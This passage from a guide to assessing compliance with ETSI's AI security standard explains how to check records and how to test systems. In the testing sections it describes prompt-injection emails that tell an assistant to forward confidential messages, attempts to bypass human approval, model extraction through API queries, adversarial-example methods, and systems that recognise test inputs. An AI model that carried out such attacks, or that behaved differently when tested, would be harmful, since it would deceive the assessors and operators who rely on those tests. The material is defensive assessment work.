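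The duty to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4) is about as easy to check as any in the standard. The requirement that the policy be "clear and accessible" is looser, but ETSI suggests that it explain how to report a vulnerability and when the company will acknowledge and resolve it. In one of ETSI's examples, a small developer promises to respond within 48 hours. The provision also requires the company to "implement" the policy, so the assessor should ask for the latest reports and compare when they arrived with when the company replied. The assessor could also check whether someone who found a prompt injection could tell from the policy that the company wanted such reports.

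Provision 5.1.3-1.3 is at the other extreme. System Operators have to apply controls to the risks they have identified, based on considerations that include cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". In effect, the operator sets the criterion for its own assessment. If two banks found the same weakness and one spent heavily on it while the other spent very little, both could conform. The guide's example rates the risk of indirect prompt injection as high for a recruitment chatbot and low for one that summarises internal documents. Those ratings are sensible, but the provision gives an assessor little basis for rejecting a "low" rating for a recruitment chatbot.

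The assessor can still check whether the company stated its risk tolerance before it made the decision, whether someone with the authority to accept the loss approved it, and whether the company treats similar risks alike. The provision does not require a written tolerance, but without one a company can hardly show that its controls are in line with its tolerance.

Four open expressions cause most of the difficulty.

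| Wording | Where it occurs | What an assessor can still check |
|---|---|---|
| "thorough" | The assessment before building a system (5.1.2-1) | It has the required contents and predates the decision |
| "comprehensive" | The asset inventory (5.2.1-1) | Components of the running system appear in it |
| "appropriate" | The system's use, given the sensitivity of its data (5.1.2-5); access measures (5.2.2-1) | The person who decided gave reasons and knew the facts |
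| "where possible" | Security updates and patches (5.4.1-1) | The Developer can explain each missing patch and has the contingency plan that 5.4.1-1.1 requires |

"Comprehensive" is the easiest of these to check because the assessor can compare the inventory with the system. For the others, a company can set out its reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. ETSI's technical report *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (TR 104 119, 2025) describes this format as suitable in theory for any documentation requirement, but warns that the argument from the smaller claims to the main one "may be highly subjective". An assurance case usefully makes a judgement easier to dispute, but someone still has to make it.

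### Training records

Training has to fit people's jobs (5.1.1-1.1). In the guide's example, engineers study secure coding, risk officers study threat modelling, and IT staff learn to maintain security controls on live systems. The assessor should ask who attended, what each group learned, and what prompted the latest change to the material. A small company can train its developers through code reviews and mentoring, in which case the review comments serve as the training record.

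Giving everyone the same slide deck suggests a failure of 5.1.1-1.1, as does a course that omits a threat the company itself considers serious. If the hospital's threat table lists prompt injection but its receptionists have never heard of it, the training does not match the threat analysis. Under 5.1.1-2, the company must require "all staff" to keep up with AI threats, so training only the AI team is not enough.

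Attendance lists show that people attended the training. Asking a few of them how they would report a suspicious answer from the chatbot takes ten minutes and gives better evidence of what they learned.

### Risk assessments and threat models

Dates matter most for 5.1.2-1, because the assessment has to be part of deciding whether to create the system. The assessor can compare its date with that of the first purchase order or the first entry in the code repository. The assessor can also check whether the document considers alternatives. The guide suggests asking whether a chatbot that only summarises text needs a large language model, or whether an algorithm built for that task would do. A document that never considers an alternative may have been written to justify a decision already taken.

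Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires the company to address the risks of every new or changed setting, so the assessor should pick several changes from the change log and look for matching revisions of the threat table. A table older than the current model is probably incomplete. For a fraud detection system, ETSI gives the examples of a new detection threshold and a new table of risky locations, either of which could open a route for evasion. ETSI's documentation guidelines support the same check, since they advise reopening documentation whenever somebody retrains, updates or otherwise modifies a system.

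Developers also have to manage the risks of functions that a model has but the system does not use (5.1.3-1.2). The assessor should ask for a list of these functions. In the guide, the company behind a text-only chatbot blocks the model's speech functions. If the model also accepts images and nobody has considered how an attacker could use them, the company has not met the provision.

Under 5.1.2-5, the Data Custodian has to ensure that the system's use is appropriate to the sensitivity of its training data. A signature shows that somebody approved the use, but not that the person knew what the data contained. Measuring the data can help. In May 2026, ETSI published a technical report (TR 104 180) with formulas for 18 data quality metrics, which cover anonymity and confidentiality as well as more familiar qualities such as accuracy. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic,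 2026) reports that the researchers who developed the metrics tried them on two public data sets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines did well. In a US census data set long used in machine learning research, age, race, sex and country together could single out some individuals, and personal information was in plain text.

A Data Custodian who approved the use of that census data because they were "anonymous" would have been wrong, and a short calculation would have shown it. An open-source tool from the group behind the metrics scores a data set against all 18, so the check need not take much work. But ETSI's report is informative, not normative, and it stresses that results depend on the context and on the available metadata. A poor score is therefore a reason to question the approval, but it does not by itself show that provision 5.1.2-5 was not met.

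### Inventories and audit trails

The guide's register for a fraud detection system lists every model with its version, source, training data and retraining history, along with the software libraries it needs. An assessor should look for the running system's components in such an inventory, which reveals omissions, and for the inventory's entries in the running system, which reveals components that the company has retired or lost track of. A cloud provider's bill is a useful third source because it lists what the company pays for, even if nobody registered it.

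A good way to check the audit trail (5.1.2-3) is to ask the Developer's staff to reconstruct a past state of the system, such as which model, system prompt and leaflets produced the hospital chatbot's answer to a patient on 3 March. If they cannot, the trail is incomplete, however many log files they have. The guide recommends that critical systems with compliance requirements store logs on media that nobody can overwrite. This is not a requirement, but a trail that an administrator can edit is weaker evidence of what that administrator did.

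Many companies will offer a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits, as their design documentation. A model card is unlikely to satisfy provision 5.2.4-1, which covers the design of the whole system and the plans for maintaining it after deployment. ETSI compared existing documentation formats with the requirements of the EU AI Act and found that most describe data well, but few properly cover technical specifications and operating limits, and most neglect controls such as monitoring and human oversight. Documentation also often lacks information about updates and modifications. An assessor with limited time should check these weak areas first. The fraud detection company in the guide provides more than a model card, keeping a record of each design decision and a schedule for retraining.

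The provision on access control (5.2.2-1) requires Developers and System Operators to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures", but it does not say that they have to put the measures in place. A company that identified a measure and then did nothing could argue that it had met 5.2.2-1. It would be harder to argue that it had met 5.2.1-2, which requires processes and tools to secure its assets. In the guide's example, only data scientists can reach the training data and only machine learning engineers can tune the model. An access review is inadequate if it still lists people who left the company last year.

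### Incident and recovery plans

Provision 5.2.1-3 requires System Operators to tailor their plans to attacks on AI. The most common risk is that a company copies its general disaster plan and adds "AI" to the title. That plan may tell staff to restore the latest backup, which could contain the poisoned model after a poisoning attack. The assessor should therefore pick an attack from the company's threat table and work through the plan step by step for that attack.

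In the guide's fraud detection example, a 20% rise in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and goes back to an earlier version of the model. In a related example, manual processes keep the service running until a tested version is ready. Both examples include a trigger, a decision and a fallback, which an assessor can look for in any plan.

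Provision 5.2.2-5 requires companies to test their plans, so the most useful record is the report on the latest exercise. It should show who took part, what went wrong, and what the company changed afterwards. It is unusual for a report to mention no problems. If the plan names a contact who has changed jobs, or a backup provider whose contract has ended, the company has not kept it up to date.

Provision 5.4.1-1.1 covers systems that cannot receive updates, among other risks. The assessor should ask for a list of these systems and the measure that protects each one. The guide gives the example of an old fraud model on a platform that cannot be upgraded, which the company isolates on the network and protects with intrusion detection. A Developer that relies on "where possible" to withhold a patch but has no such measure fails to meet the intent of 5.4.1-1 and the explicit wording of 5.4.1-1.1.

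### Supplier due diligence

A supplier file should show what the company found out and what it did as a result. An ordinary security questionnaire is not enough for provision 5.1.2-4, which requires an assessment of risks specific to AI, such as a backdoor in a model. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes AI supply chains as resting on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. A reviewer can quickly check whether a file covers all three. A file that covers the cloud provider and the software but not the source of the data is incomplete.

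The guide advises companies to ask their providers for evidence that they follow TS 104 223. A small organisation that cannot get this evidence can read the provider's documentation and note its findings on a wiki page. Both are reasonable starting points, but both rely on the provider's description of itself, so the assessor should note which answers someone has verified.

For secure supply chain processes (5.2.3-1), many companies keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. ETSI points out that these lists do not cover models or data sets and that equivalents for AI are still emerging. A complete list is therefore no evidence about the model. Until the AI equivalents mature, ETSI suggests recording the origin of models and data in the company's development tools and comparing file checksums.

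The guide is generous about poorly documented components. In one example, a fraud detection company finds a model on a public website that produces fewer false alarms than any other. The model has no documentation, and its developer cannot supply any. The company adopts it anyway, recording a comparison with the alternatives and its commercial reason, which is that fewer false alarms help it compete. This written reason probably satisfies 5.2.3-2, but the commercial advantage does not make the model safer.

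The protection comes from the risk assessment and mitigating controls under 5.2.3-2.1. Here the company scans the model file for malicious code, tests the model against adversarial inputs, and uses it at first only on low-risk cases. An assessor can confirm from the records that the company took these steps, but not that they were enough. Signs of failure include a justification dated after the model went live and a risk assessment with the same wording for every supplier.

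### Training data sources

Provision 5.2.4-2 requires the Developer to document how it obtained its public training data, where the data came from and how the model uses them. It explains that public data may be poisoned and that developers are likely to discover this only after training, "if at all". Checks before training help, but a careful attacker can make a harmful record look ordinary.

Suppose a public forum's owners announce in June that attackers planted false posts there between 3 and 9 March. A Developer with good records can see that it copied the forum on 5 March and used the text to train versions 4 and 5 of its model. It can then withdraw those versions, remove the posts and retrain. Without records, it would have to guess which versions were affected or retrain everything. Good records can greatly shorten the time between someone else's discovery of an attack and the company's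 response, although they do not prevent the attack.

However, the mandatory provision does not mention the date. Only the advisory provision 5.2.4-2.1 mentions the web address and the time of collection. A Developer could conform by recording that its data came from the forum and still be unable to tell whether it copied the site before, during or after the attack. An assessor who finds no dates can record only a departure from advice, even though the record is much less useful without them.

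Even with a perfect source record, an assessor cannot tell whether the data were clean. The record helps only once somebody suspects false posts and needs to know where to look. An address and a date also do not preserve the page's contents, so the Developer needs a stored copy or a hash of the data to know exactly what the model learned from. Provision 5.2.4-2 covers only public data, so for data that the company bought or collected itself, the assessor has to rely on the audit trail under 5.1.2-3.

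ETSI's metrics make the completeness of a source record easier to state. For N entries with M required facts each, ETSI defines completeness as

C = (number of values present) / (N × M)

Provision 5.2.4-2 lists three facts to record for each public source of training data. If a Developer used 40 public sources, its record should contain 120 values, and if 12 are missing, completeness is 108/120, or 90%. The standard sets no minimum, but since the duty applies to all public training data, each gap is a finding. Completeness measures only whether each field has a value, so a fully filled-in record would score 100% even if every source field contained "internet". The assessor should therefore also measure accuracy, which ETSI defines as the share of values that match a trusted reference. Here the reference could be the logs of the software that downloaded the data.

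### Notices to users

More of the 36 provisions concern notices than any other type of record, and these provisions are among the easiest to check because most notices have a date and a known audience. The assessor should compare the notices with the release history. Provision 5.2.3-4 requires System Operators to tell End-users about a model update before it happens, so a single update without an earlier notice is a failure. The guide suggests giving a month's notice and providing a test version for at least a month. A hospital that rents a language model may not know when the provider changes it, and then it cannot warn anyone, so the assessor should check what the hospital's contract says about changes.

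Some provisions also cover the content of user documentation. Operators have to explain how they use people's data (5.3.1-1), give guidance on using the system (5.3.1-2), and describe its limitations and likely failures (5.3.1-2.1). In the guide, users of the fraud detection system learn that it may be less accurate in unusual market conditions, and users of a recruitment chatbot learn that it no longer accepts Word documents and that this protects it from certain attacks. An assessor can compare such guidance with the developer's test results and the threat table. If the user guidance omits a weakness that the company knows about, compliance with 5.3.1-2.1 is in doubt, as is compliance with 5.1.3-2, which requires operators to pass on threats that the developer could not resolve.

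"Accessible" is open to interpretation, but the guide repeatedly refers to version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which set out criteria that an assessor can apply to a web page. The standard does not require companies to use these guidelines. If a company does, the assessor can rely on those criteria rather than on opinion alone.

ETSI's timeliness formula, meant for data, can also be applied to update notices. It gives the share of records that arrived within an agreed time. If an operator promised a month's notice and gave it for 9 of its last 12 updates, the rate is 75%. The three late notices do not necessarily breach 5.2.3-4, which sets no period, but they show that the operator did not always follow its own process.

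### Disposal records

When a company decommissions a system, it has to involve the Data Custodian and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details (5.5.1-2). The deletion log should list what the company deleted, where, how and when, and should match the inventory. In the guide's fraud detection example, the company deletes its past transactions, model weights and configurations, and Data Custodians validate the deletions. For a chatbot, the Data Custodian also verifies the deletion of data the company sent to the model's provider for further training.

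Copies are the data most likely to be missed, so the assessor should ask about backups, test environments, laptops and suppliers. A certificate that names a server but not the data on it is weak evidence, and a Data Custodian's approval dated after the deletion suggests that the company sought it only as a formality. The standard does not define "securely", but the guide refers to NIST's guidelines on wiping storage media, which an assessor can use to judge the method.

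No record can prove that every copy has been deleted. A disposal procedure is a good sign for a system still in use, but neither provision requires one in advance.

### The charge of rewarding paperwork

The criticism that record checks reward paperwork is largely fair when it comes to adequacy. A company with weak security and a good technical writer could produce most of these records, while a small, careful team might have few of them. An operator can meet 5.1.3-1.3 with a high tolerance for risk, and reading a recovery plan won't show whether it would work during a real attack.

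The charge is weaker for existence and completeness, provided that the assessor compares each record with something the company did not write for the assessment. The assessor can check the inventory against the running system, the threat table against the change log, and the notices against the release dates. Inventing a year of documents that agree with each other and with the logs of several systems is probably more work than keeping honest records.

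Some of the records are also security measures. Tracing a poisoned web page through a model's versions requires documentation, and an incident team will lose time if it has no record of which components depend on each other.

Under the guide, the careful team of five can submit modest evidence, such as wiki pages, task tracker entries, and a template for contributors to state where their data came from. An assessor should often prefer these to a polished manual, because people wrote them while doing the work.

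If a provision requires a record, a missing one is strong evidence of failure, but a good one is only moderate evidence of security. The assessor's findings should reflect this difference. For example, records can support a finding that the company tested its recovery plan in May and corrected two faults, but not a finding that the company can recover from an attack.

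## Checking provisions by testing the system

The other 13 mandatory provisions concern what a system does or allows, so the assessor has to inspect, measure or attack it. Some of these tests give a yes or no, but others produce a number, and ETSI gives no value to compare it with.

| Provision | Duty | Test | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release hashes for shared model components | Recompute the hashes | An exact match |
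| 5.1.2-6 | Limit the system's permissions on other systems | List the permissions and try the doubtful ones | Whether a function needs each permission |
| 5.2.2-3 | Separate development from other environments | Try to cross the boundary | Whether the attempt succeeds |
| 5.4.2-1 | Log system and user actions | Perform actions and look for the entries | Whether the entries exist |
| 5.2.1-4 | Protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | Try to read the data from the wrong account | Whether the attempt succeeds |
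| 5.2.1-4.1 | Check and sanitise data and inputs | Submit faulty and malicious records | No minimum share to catch |
| 5.2.1-4.2 | Protect confidential training data and model weights | Try to copy them | Whether protection is "proportionate" |
| 5.1.4-3 | Maintain the technical measures behind human oversight | Try to bypass a reviewer; plant wrong outputs | No minimum share to catch |
| 5.2.2-2 | Mitigate attacks through an API | Send queries until the API refuses them | No sufficient limit |
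| 5.2.3-3 | Rerun evaluations on released models | Repeat part of the evaluation | Whether the company reran them |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test before release | Match the test to the released version | Whether a test took place |
| 5.2.5-2 | Test before deployment | Match the test to the deployed system | Whether a test took place |
| 5.1.2-2 | Withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | Attack the system and make parts of it fail | No criterion |

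The assessor should attack a copy of the hospital's chatbot where possible, because a successful attack on the live one could cancel real appointments. The copy needs the same model version, prompt, settings and permissions as the original. If another company runs the model, the assessor also needs that company's consent.

### Tests with a definite answer

To check hashes (5.2.4-1.2), the assessor downloads the model as a customer would, lists every file, and compares each file's hash with the published hash. Changing even one byte of a file will cause a mismatch. The check also fails if a shared component has no published hash, and small configuration files are easy to forget. ETSI suggests that publishers of open models put the hashes on their own website and code repository as well as on the site that hosts the model. The assessor should use the hashes from the publisher's website or repository,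 since an attacker who replaced a file on the hosting site could have replaced its hash there too. A match shows that the file is the one the Developer released, but does not show that the file is safe.

To check permissions (5.1.2-6), the administrator of the hospital's booking system can export the rights of the chatbot's account, and the assessor then looks for a function that needs each right. Suppose the chatbot only finds, books and cancels appointments, but its account also has the right to read patients' notes. The assessor logs in with that account and requests a note. If the booking system returns it, the hospital has granted a permission that no function requires.

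This test has to use the account directly. If a tester asks the chatbot for a note and it refuses, that shows only that the model declined this time, and an attacker may find words that change its answer. In the guide, ETSI similarly advises companies to assess all possible states of the model, not just the expected ones. It also suggests examining what happens if the system uses its connections in the wrong order, for example if the chatbot cancels an appointment before checking who is asking.

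Provision 5.2.2-3 requires separate environments for development and model tuning. The assessor can try to open the training data from a production server, and to change the live model from an account meant for development. The provision also confines non-public training data to the training and development environments. This is harder to check because the phishing company's production servers hold customers' emails anyway, so finding one there proves little. The assessor can instead search for a fictional email that exists only in the training set. If it turns up in production, somebody has copied training data there.

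To check logging (5.4.2-1), the assessor performs a list of actions at known times and looks for each one in the logs. For the chatbot, the list might include a failed login, a question, a cancelled appointment and a change to the system prompt. ETSI does not say which actions a log must contain, but it gives purposes for logging, including investigating incidents. A log that omits the cancellation fails that purpose, because nobody could find out later which account cancelled the appointment.

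### Data, inputs and human approval

An assessor can test 5.2.1-4 by trying to read training data from an account without the right to do so. The test also shows whether anyone notices the attempt, and ETSI recommends automatic alerts for unauthorised access. For the confidential data and weights covered by 5.2.1-4.2, the guide only refers back to its examples for 5.2.1-4, such as encryption and role-based access. It does not explain what makes a protection proportionate. If an assessor could copy the weights from an ordinary staff account, the protection would be hard to defend under any reading, but a failed attempt would not settle whether it is proportionate.

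Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires checks on data and inputs when a company designs a model and when it revises the model in response to feedback. The phishing filter retrains every week on customers' reports, so it needs these checks every week. The assessor could submit 50 false reports to a copy of the system and count how many reach the training set. If all 50 do, there is probably no check. If only 10 do, there is a check, but the standard does not specify how effective it must be.

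Human oversight (5.1.4-3) needs two tests. The phishing company relies on customers to approve each email before its assistant sends it. The assessor first tries to make the assistant send an email without approval, which gives a pass or fail result. The assessor then tests how well people use the approval step. If the assessor plants 20 harmful drafts among 200 ordinary ones and reviewers approve 8 of the harmful drafts, the approval step misses 40% of them. ETSI recommends measuring the accuracy of reviewers' decisions and warns against designs that condition people to click "approve". Neither document sets a minimum accuracy.

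### Limits on API use

If a Developer relies on a rate limit to protect its API (5.2.2-2), the assessor can find the limit by sending queries faster and faster until the API refuses them. The assessor can also check whether a second account gets a fresh allowance, whether one request can contain a hundred emails, and whether anyone receives an alert. These checks often matter more than the exact limit.

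No rate limit is sufficient in general, but an assessor can work out how well a limit protects against a particular attack. Suppose copying the phishing filter takes 100,000 queries.

| Limit per account | Accounts | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 a minute | 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 a minute | 1 | 7 days |
| 10 a minute | 10 | 17 hours |
| 1,000 a day | 1 | 100 days |

The third row shows why a limit per account is weak if accounts are free. The limit in the last row might suit a small customer but would be useless to one that checks 5,000 emails a day. Whether 100 days is long enough depends on how often the company changes its model and what a copy would be worth to a competitor. The company should have considered both in its threat analysis.

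The provision gives a rate limit only as an example, so a Developer could conform with other controls. ETSI also suggests software that flags unusual patterns of queries. To test that software, the assessor has to send the kind of queries that a copying attack needs and record how many get through before it raises an alert.

### The duty to withstand attacks

Under 5.1.2-2, Developers and System Operators have to design and build their systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Unexpected inputs and system failure are easier to test than adversarial attacks. The assessor can send the hospital's chatbot an empty message, 50 pages of text or a question in a language it does not support, and can disconnect the language model to see what patients get instead. There is no definition of an acceptable response, but few people would dispute that a prewritten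 reply is better than an error page that contains patient data.

The part on attacks lacks four things that a tester needs. The last column shows how the phishing company might supply them.

| Missing | Why the result depends on it | Possible choice for the phishing filter |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | A former employee knows more than a customer | A customer with one account and no inside knowledge |
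| The attacks | A system can resist one kind and fail against another | Rewording, look-alike characters, text placed in an image |
| The budget | More tries or larger changes make success likelier | 50 queries for each email, and the malicious link still has to work |
| The pass mark | Few systems stop every attack | At most 5% of phishing emails that the filter used to catch get through |

The provision is impossible to meet without a budget that limits how much an attack may change an input. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that sets no such limit. It therefore always finds an input that the model gets wrong, so every image classifier would fail a test with no budget.

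A workable reading of 5.1.2-2 is that the company must decide which attacks its system has to resist, build defences against them, and show by testing that the defences work. A literal reading would require something that probably no system can do, while a loose one would require only that the designers had attacks in mind.

The guide supports this reading. ETSI advises companies to model threats during design, choose standard controls against them, document each control, and link it to specific test cases that verify that it works. For a chatbot, ETSI gives the example of input validation against prompt injection. For fraud detection, it lists controls against poisoning, evasion and model extraction. ETSI also explains that organisations do not always prevent breaches and need to plan for them, so withstanding an attack includes detecting and recovering from it.

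With this advice, the assessor can trace each threat to a control, a test case and a result, and any missing step is a finding. If the phishing company lists hidden instructions in emails as a threat and customer approval as the control, but has never tested whether the assistant can get around the approval, it has not shown that it meets 5.1.2-2.

However, a complete chain can end in a bad result. The company might test its filter properly and find that 40% of reworded phishing emails get through. The guide sets no pass mark, so the company or its customer has to set one. They should write it down before the test, since people who have already seen the 40% are more likely to accept it. The assessor should also report a criterion that avoids the difficult attacks, such as "withstands all tested attacks" when nobody tried rewording, because meeting it shows little about the filter.

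### Duties to run a test

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires Developers to ensure that everything they release to System Operators or End-users has been tested "as part of a security assessment process". It doesn't require a passing result, so a Developer could release a model that failed every test and still meet the provision. Provision 5.2.5-2, which requires System Operators to test before deployment with the Developers' support, doesn't require a passing result either.

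A bad test result still has consequences under other provisions. System Operators have to apply controls to the risk it identifies (5.1.3-1.3), and if the Developer cannot resolve the threat, it has to tell the System Operators (5.1.3-2). The result is also evidence against conformity with 5.1.2-2. The assessor should therefore check the test report's findings as well as its date.

An assessor who only reads the test report is doing a record check, which cannot establish that the company tested the system now in use. The assessor can also compare the version in the report with the running version and repeat a sample of the test cases. In the guide, ETSI advises companies to base the scope of their tests on their threat models. A chatbot that accepts PDF files, for example, needs tests for instructions hidden in PDFs. A report that covers only the web server and the login page describes a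 security test but provides little information about the AI.

Provision 5.2.3-3 requires companies to "re-run evaluations" on released models they intend to use. The guide is more lenient, suggesting that a chatbot's owner could consult other people's evaluations of the language model instead of running its own. Because the provision requires a rerun, the assessor should ask to see at least one evaluation that the company ran itself. The assessor should expect small differences when repeating it, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

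### How ETSI's testing report divides up attacks

ETSI published TR 104 066 in July 2024. It covers only the machine learning component, not how that component works with the rest of a system. A tester needs it to provide ways to create test cases, ways to decide whether each case has passed, and measures of when to stop testing.

The report compares 20 techniques for creating inputs that a model gets wrong. Twelve require the tester to have full knowledge of the model, and eight require none.

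| Knowledge | Approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Use the gradient, which shows how each part of the input affects the error | Fast gradient sign method |
| Full | Use the internals in other ways | Stretching parts of an image |
| None | Build a substitute model, attack it, and try the results on the real one | Any full-knowledge technique |
| None | Estimate the gradient from the model's answers | Zeroth-order optimisation |
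| None | Search by trial and error | Boundary attack |

The *fast gradient sign method* takes a single step. For an input x with correct label y, the tester computes the gradient of the model's error L with respect to x and changes every feature by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Suppose three pixels have brightness 0.60, 0.30 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradient is 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, and ε is 0.05, the new values are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.85. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, so the second pixel changes as much as the first although it has less influence. The method is fast, but ETSI rates the quality of its examples as low, meaning that they tend to differ more from the original than those of other methods. Projected gradient descent repeats the step in smaller amounts and usually does better, so a claim that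 a model resists the one-step method is, on its own, weak evidence of robustness.

The *boundary attack* needs only the model's final answer. The tester first adds a random change to the input that is large enough to make the model wrong. The attack then moves the altered input back towards the original until it reaches the boundary where the answer would become correct. From there it takes many small random steps along the boundary, keeps those that bring it closer to the original, and returns the closest input it has found that the model still gets wrong. This takes many queries, so a limit on API use can make the attack impractical. For another search method, the square attack, ETSI rates query efficiency as low in its table and high in its text, so a tester should not plan a query budget from these ratings alone.

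A full-knowledge attack comes closer to showing the model's worst-case weakness, while a query-only attack through the real interface shows what an outsider could do with the rate limits and alarms in place. An assessor who can do only one should choose the one that best matches the attacker in the company's threat table. Keeping the model secret helps less than a company might hope because, as ETSI notes, inputs made to fool one model often fool another with a different design or different training data.

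That property lets testers collect attacks and reuse them. But ETSI warns that testers have to make sure the system is not designed to recognise the test examples and behave differently for them. A tester should always include some attacks that the company has never seen.

Most of these techniques come from work on images, and none of the 20 is a prompt injection. A tester can brighten a pixel by 0.05 but cannot make an equivalent change to a word, so the practical way to test the phishing filter is to replace words, query the filter, and keep the replacements that lower its phishing score. For the assistant, the tester writes emails with hidden instructions, such as to forward a confidential message to an address the tester controls, and rewrites them after each failed attempt.

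### Knowing the right answer

A *test oracle* is the mechanism that decides whether a test has passed. It can count an answer as wrong only if somebody knows the right one. ETSI considers the test oracle a particular difficulty with AI because nobody knows all the expected results in advance.

Attacks that make small changes to a labelled input largely avoid the problem. If an expert has labelled an X-ray as showing a fracture, the label still holds after a change to the image that is too small to see. The assistant is also easy to judge, because the tester can check whether the confidential message arrived at their address.

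When there is no label, the tester can use a *metamorphic relation*, a known relation between the outputs for two inputs. ETSI's simplest example is the sine function, where sin x must equal sin(x + 2π) even if nobody knows either value. For the phishing filter, changing the recipient's first name should not change the verdict. If it does, at least one verdict is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

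*Differential testing* runs the same input through a second system and investigates any disagreement. The second system can also have errors, and the test will miss a mistake that both systems make, which is a real risk when two products use the same underlying language model. Finally, a statistical oracle gives a probability, rather than a verdict, that a test has passed, so the assessor must decide how high a probability is enough.

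### Coverage measures

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests run. Researchers have proposed similar measures for neural networks, and the simplest is neuron coverage. A neuron counts as active for an input if its output is above a threshold. Here are the outputs of five neurons for three test inputs, with a threshold of 0.

| Neuron | Input A | Input B | Input C | Active at least once |
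|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |

Four of the five neurons are active at least once, so coverage is 4/5, or 80%. The formula printed in ETSI's report counts only neurons that are active for *every* input. Only neuron 1 meets that condition, so coverage under this formula is 20%. Adding tests could never raise that figure and might lower it, which makes no sense for a measure of progress. An assessor who receives a coverage figure should ask which version the tester used.

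A finer measure divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If neuron 1 ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, its outputs of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 fall into three of the four sections, so its coverage is 75%. Other measures count outputs outside the training range, or measure how much the neuron activity caused by a test input differs from the activity caused by the training data.

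High neuron coverage does not show that a model is robust. In 2019, two years after the measure appeared, Yizhen Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. ETSI cites their work and concludes that nobody should rely on coverage alone. The result is not very surprising, because switching a neuron on does not test any particular behaviour, whereas running a line of code can expose a fault in that line. An attack can also succeed through a combination of neurons that are all active in normal use. Coverage can help a tester notice that the inputs are too much alike, but it cannot support a finding under 5.1.2-2.

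ETSI recommends measuring robustness directly. A model is locally robust at an input if no change smaller than a distance δ alters its answer. One way to establish this uses the Lipschitz constant λ, which limits how fast the output f can change:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

If λ is 20 and an attacker can change the input by at most 0.01, the output can change by at most 0.2. A score 0.3 above the decision threshold is then safe from that attacker. But for large networks, λ can take too much computation to find, and extending the guarantee to every possible input may be infeasible. ETSI adds that testers can use such a measure to decide when to stop only if a goal is specified beforehand, for example as a robustness requirement, but the baseline standard does not specify one.

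### Whether newer documents fill the gap

ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) comes from a different committee, which works on general testing methods. It is broader than TR 104 066, covering a system from the first business decisions through training and integration to operation. It describes 11 test methods, from adversarial attacks to reviews, and covers the test process, including reporting and the exit criteria that define when testing is complete. It is therefore the better source for planning a whole test programme and for the integration tests that TR 104 066 leaves out. But because it is a technical report, it cannot set a binding pass mark.

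ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), TS 104 033, covers the hardware and basic software on which AI runs in data centres and at the edge of networks. It is a technical specification, so it can set requirements, and several of them are much easier to test than those of EN 304 223.

| Requirement in TS 104 033 | Test |
|---|---|
| External physical interfaces, such as debugging ports, shall be disabled after manufacture | Connect to the port |
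| Remote access with full administrator rights shall be prohibited | Try to log in |
| No tenant shall be able to access another tenant's content | Open two accounts and try |
| A tenant's resources shall not exceed a preconfigured quota | Request more than the quota |

Each of these provisions names an object and a property, and the criterion is obvious. But they are mostly conventional security requirements, and the wording is looser for attacks on models. The platform "should", rather than must, offer a service that detects such attacks, and the service "should" cover attacks such as altered inputs and model stealing, with "minimal" overhead. The provisions set no detection rate or limit on false alarms.

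An annex maps the platform's requirements to EN 304 223. For 5.1.2-2, ETSI lists four groups of measures and says the platform "should" comply with each. Against adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, it names only the group on secure response, which covers monitoring network traffic, detecting intrusions and spotting anomalies in the operating system. None of these would distinguish a reworded phishing email from ordinary traffic. The annex links the detection of attacks on models to system failure instead, which may be a mistake. TS 104 033 states its platform requirements in a more testable form, but it does not close the gap in 5.1.2-2.

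### What the numbers can support

The basic result of an attack test is the attack success rate, the number of successes s divided by the number of trials n. The trials should include only inputs that the system handled correctly before the attack, because otherwise ordinary errors count as successful attacks.

A rate from a limited number of trials is uncertain, so it needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well for small rates. With p = s/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

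[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Suppose 12 of 200 reworded phishing emails get past a company's filter. That is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 10.2%. If the company's limit is 5%, the test has not shown whether the filter meets it. If 120 of 2,000 emails get through, the rate is the same but the interval runs from just above 5.0% to 7.1%, which is evidence that the filter does not meet the limit.

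If no attack succeeds, the observed rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If it were p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

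For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation. Ten failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. Even if the true rate were only 0.3%, as in the last row, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate therefore protects a system only if something else limits the number of attempts.

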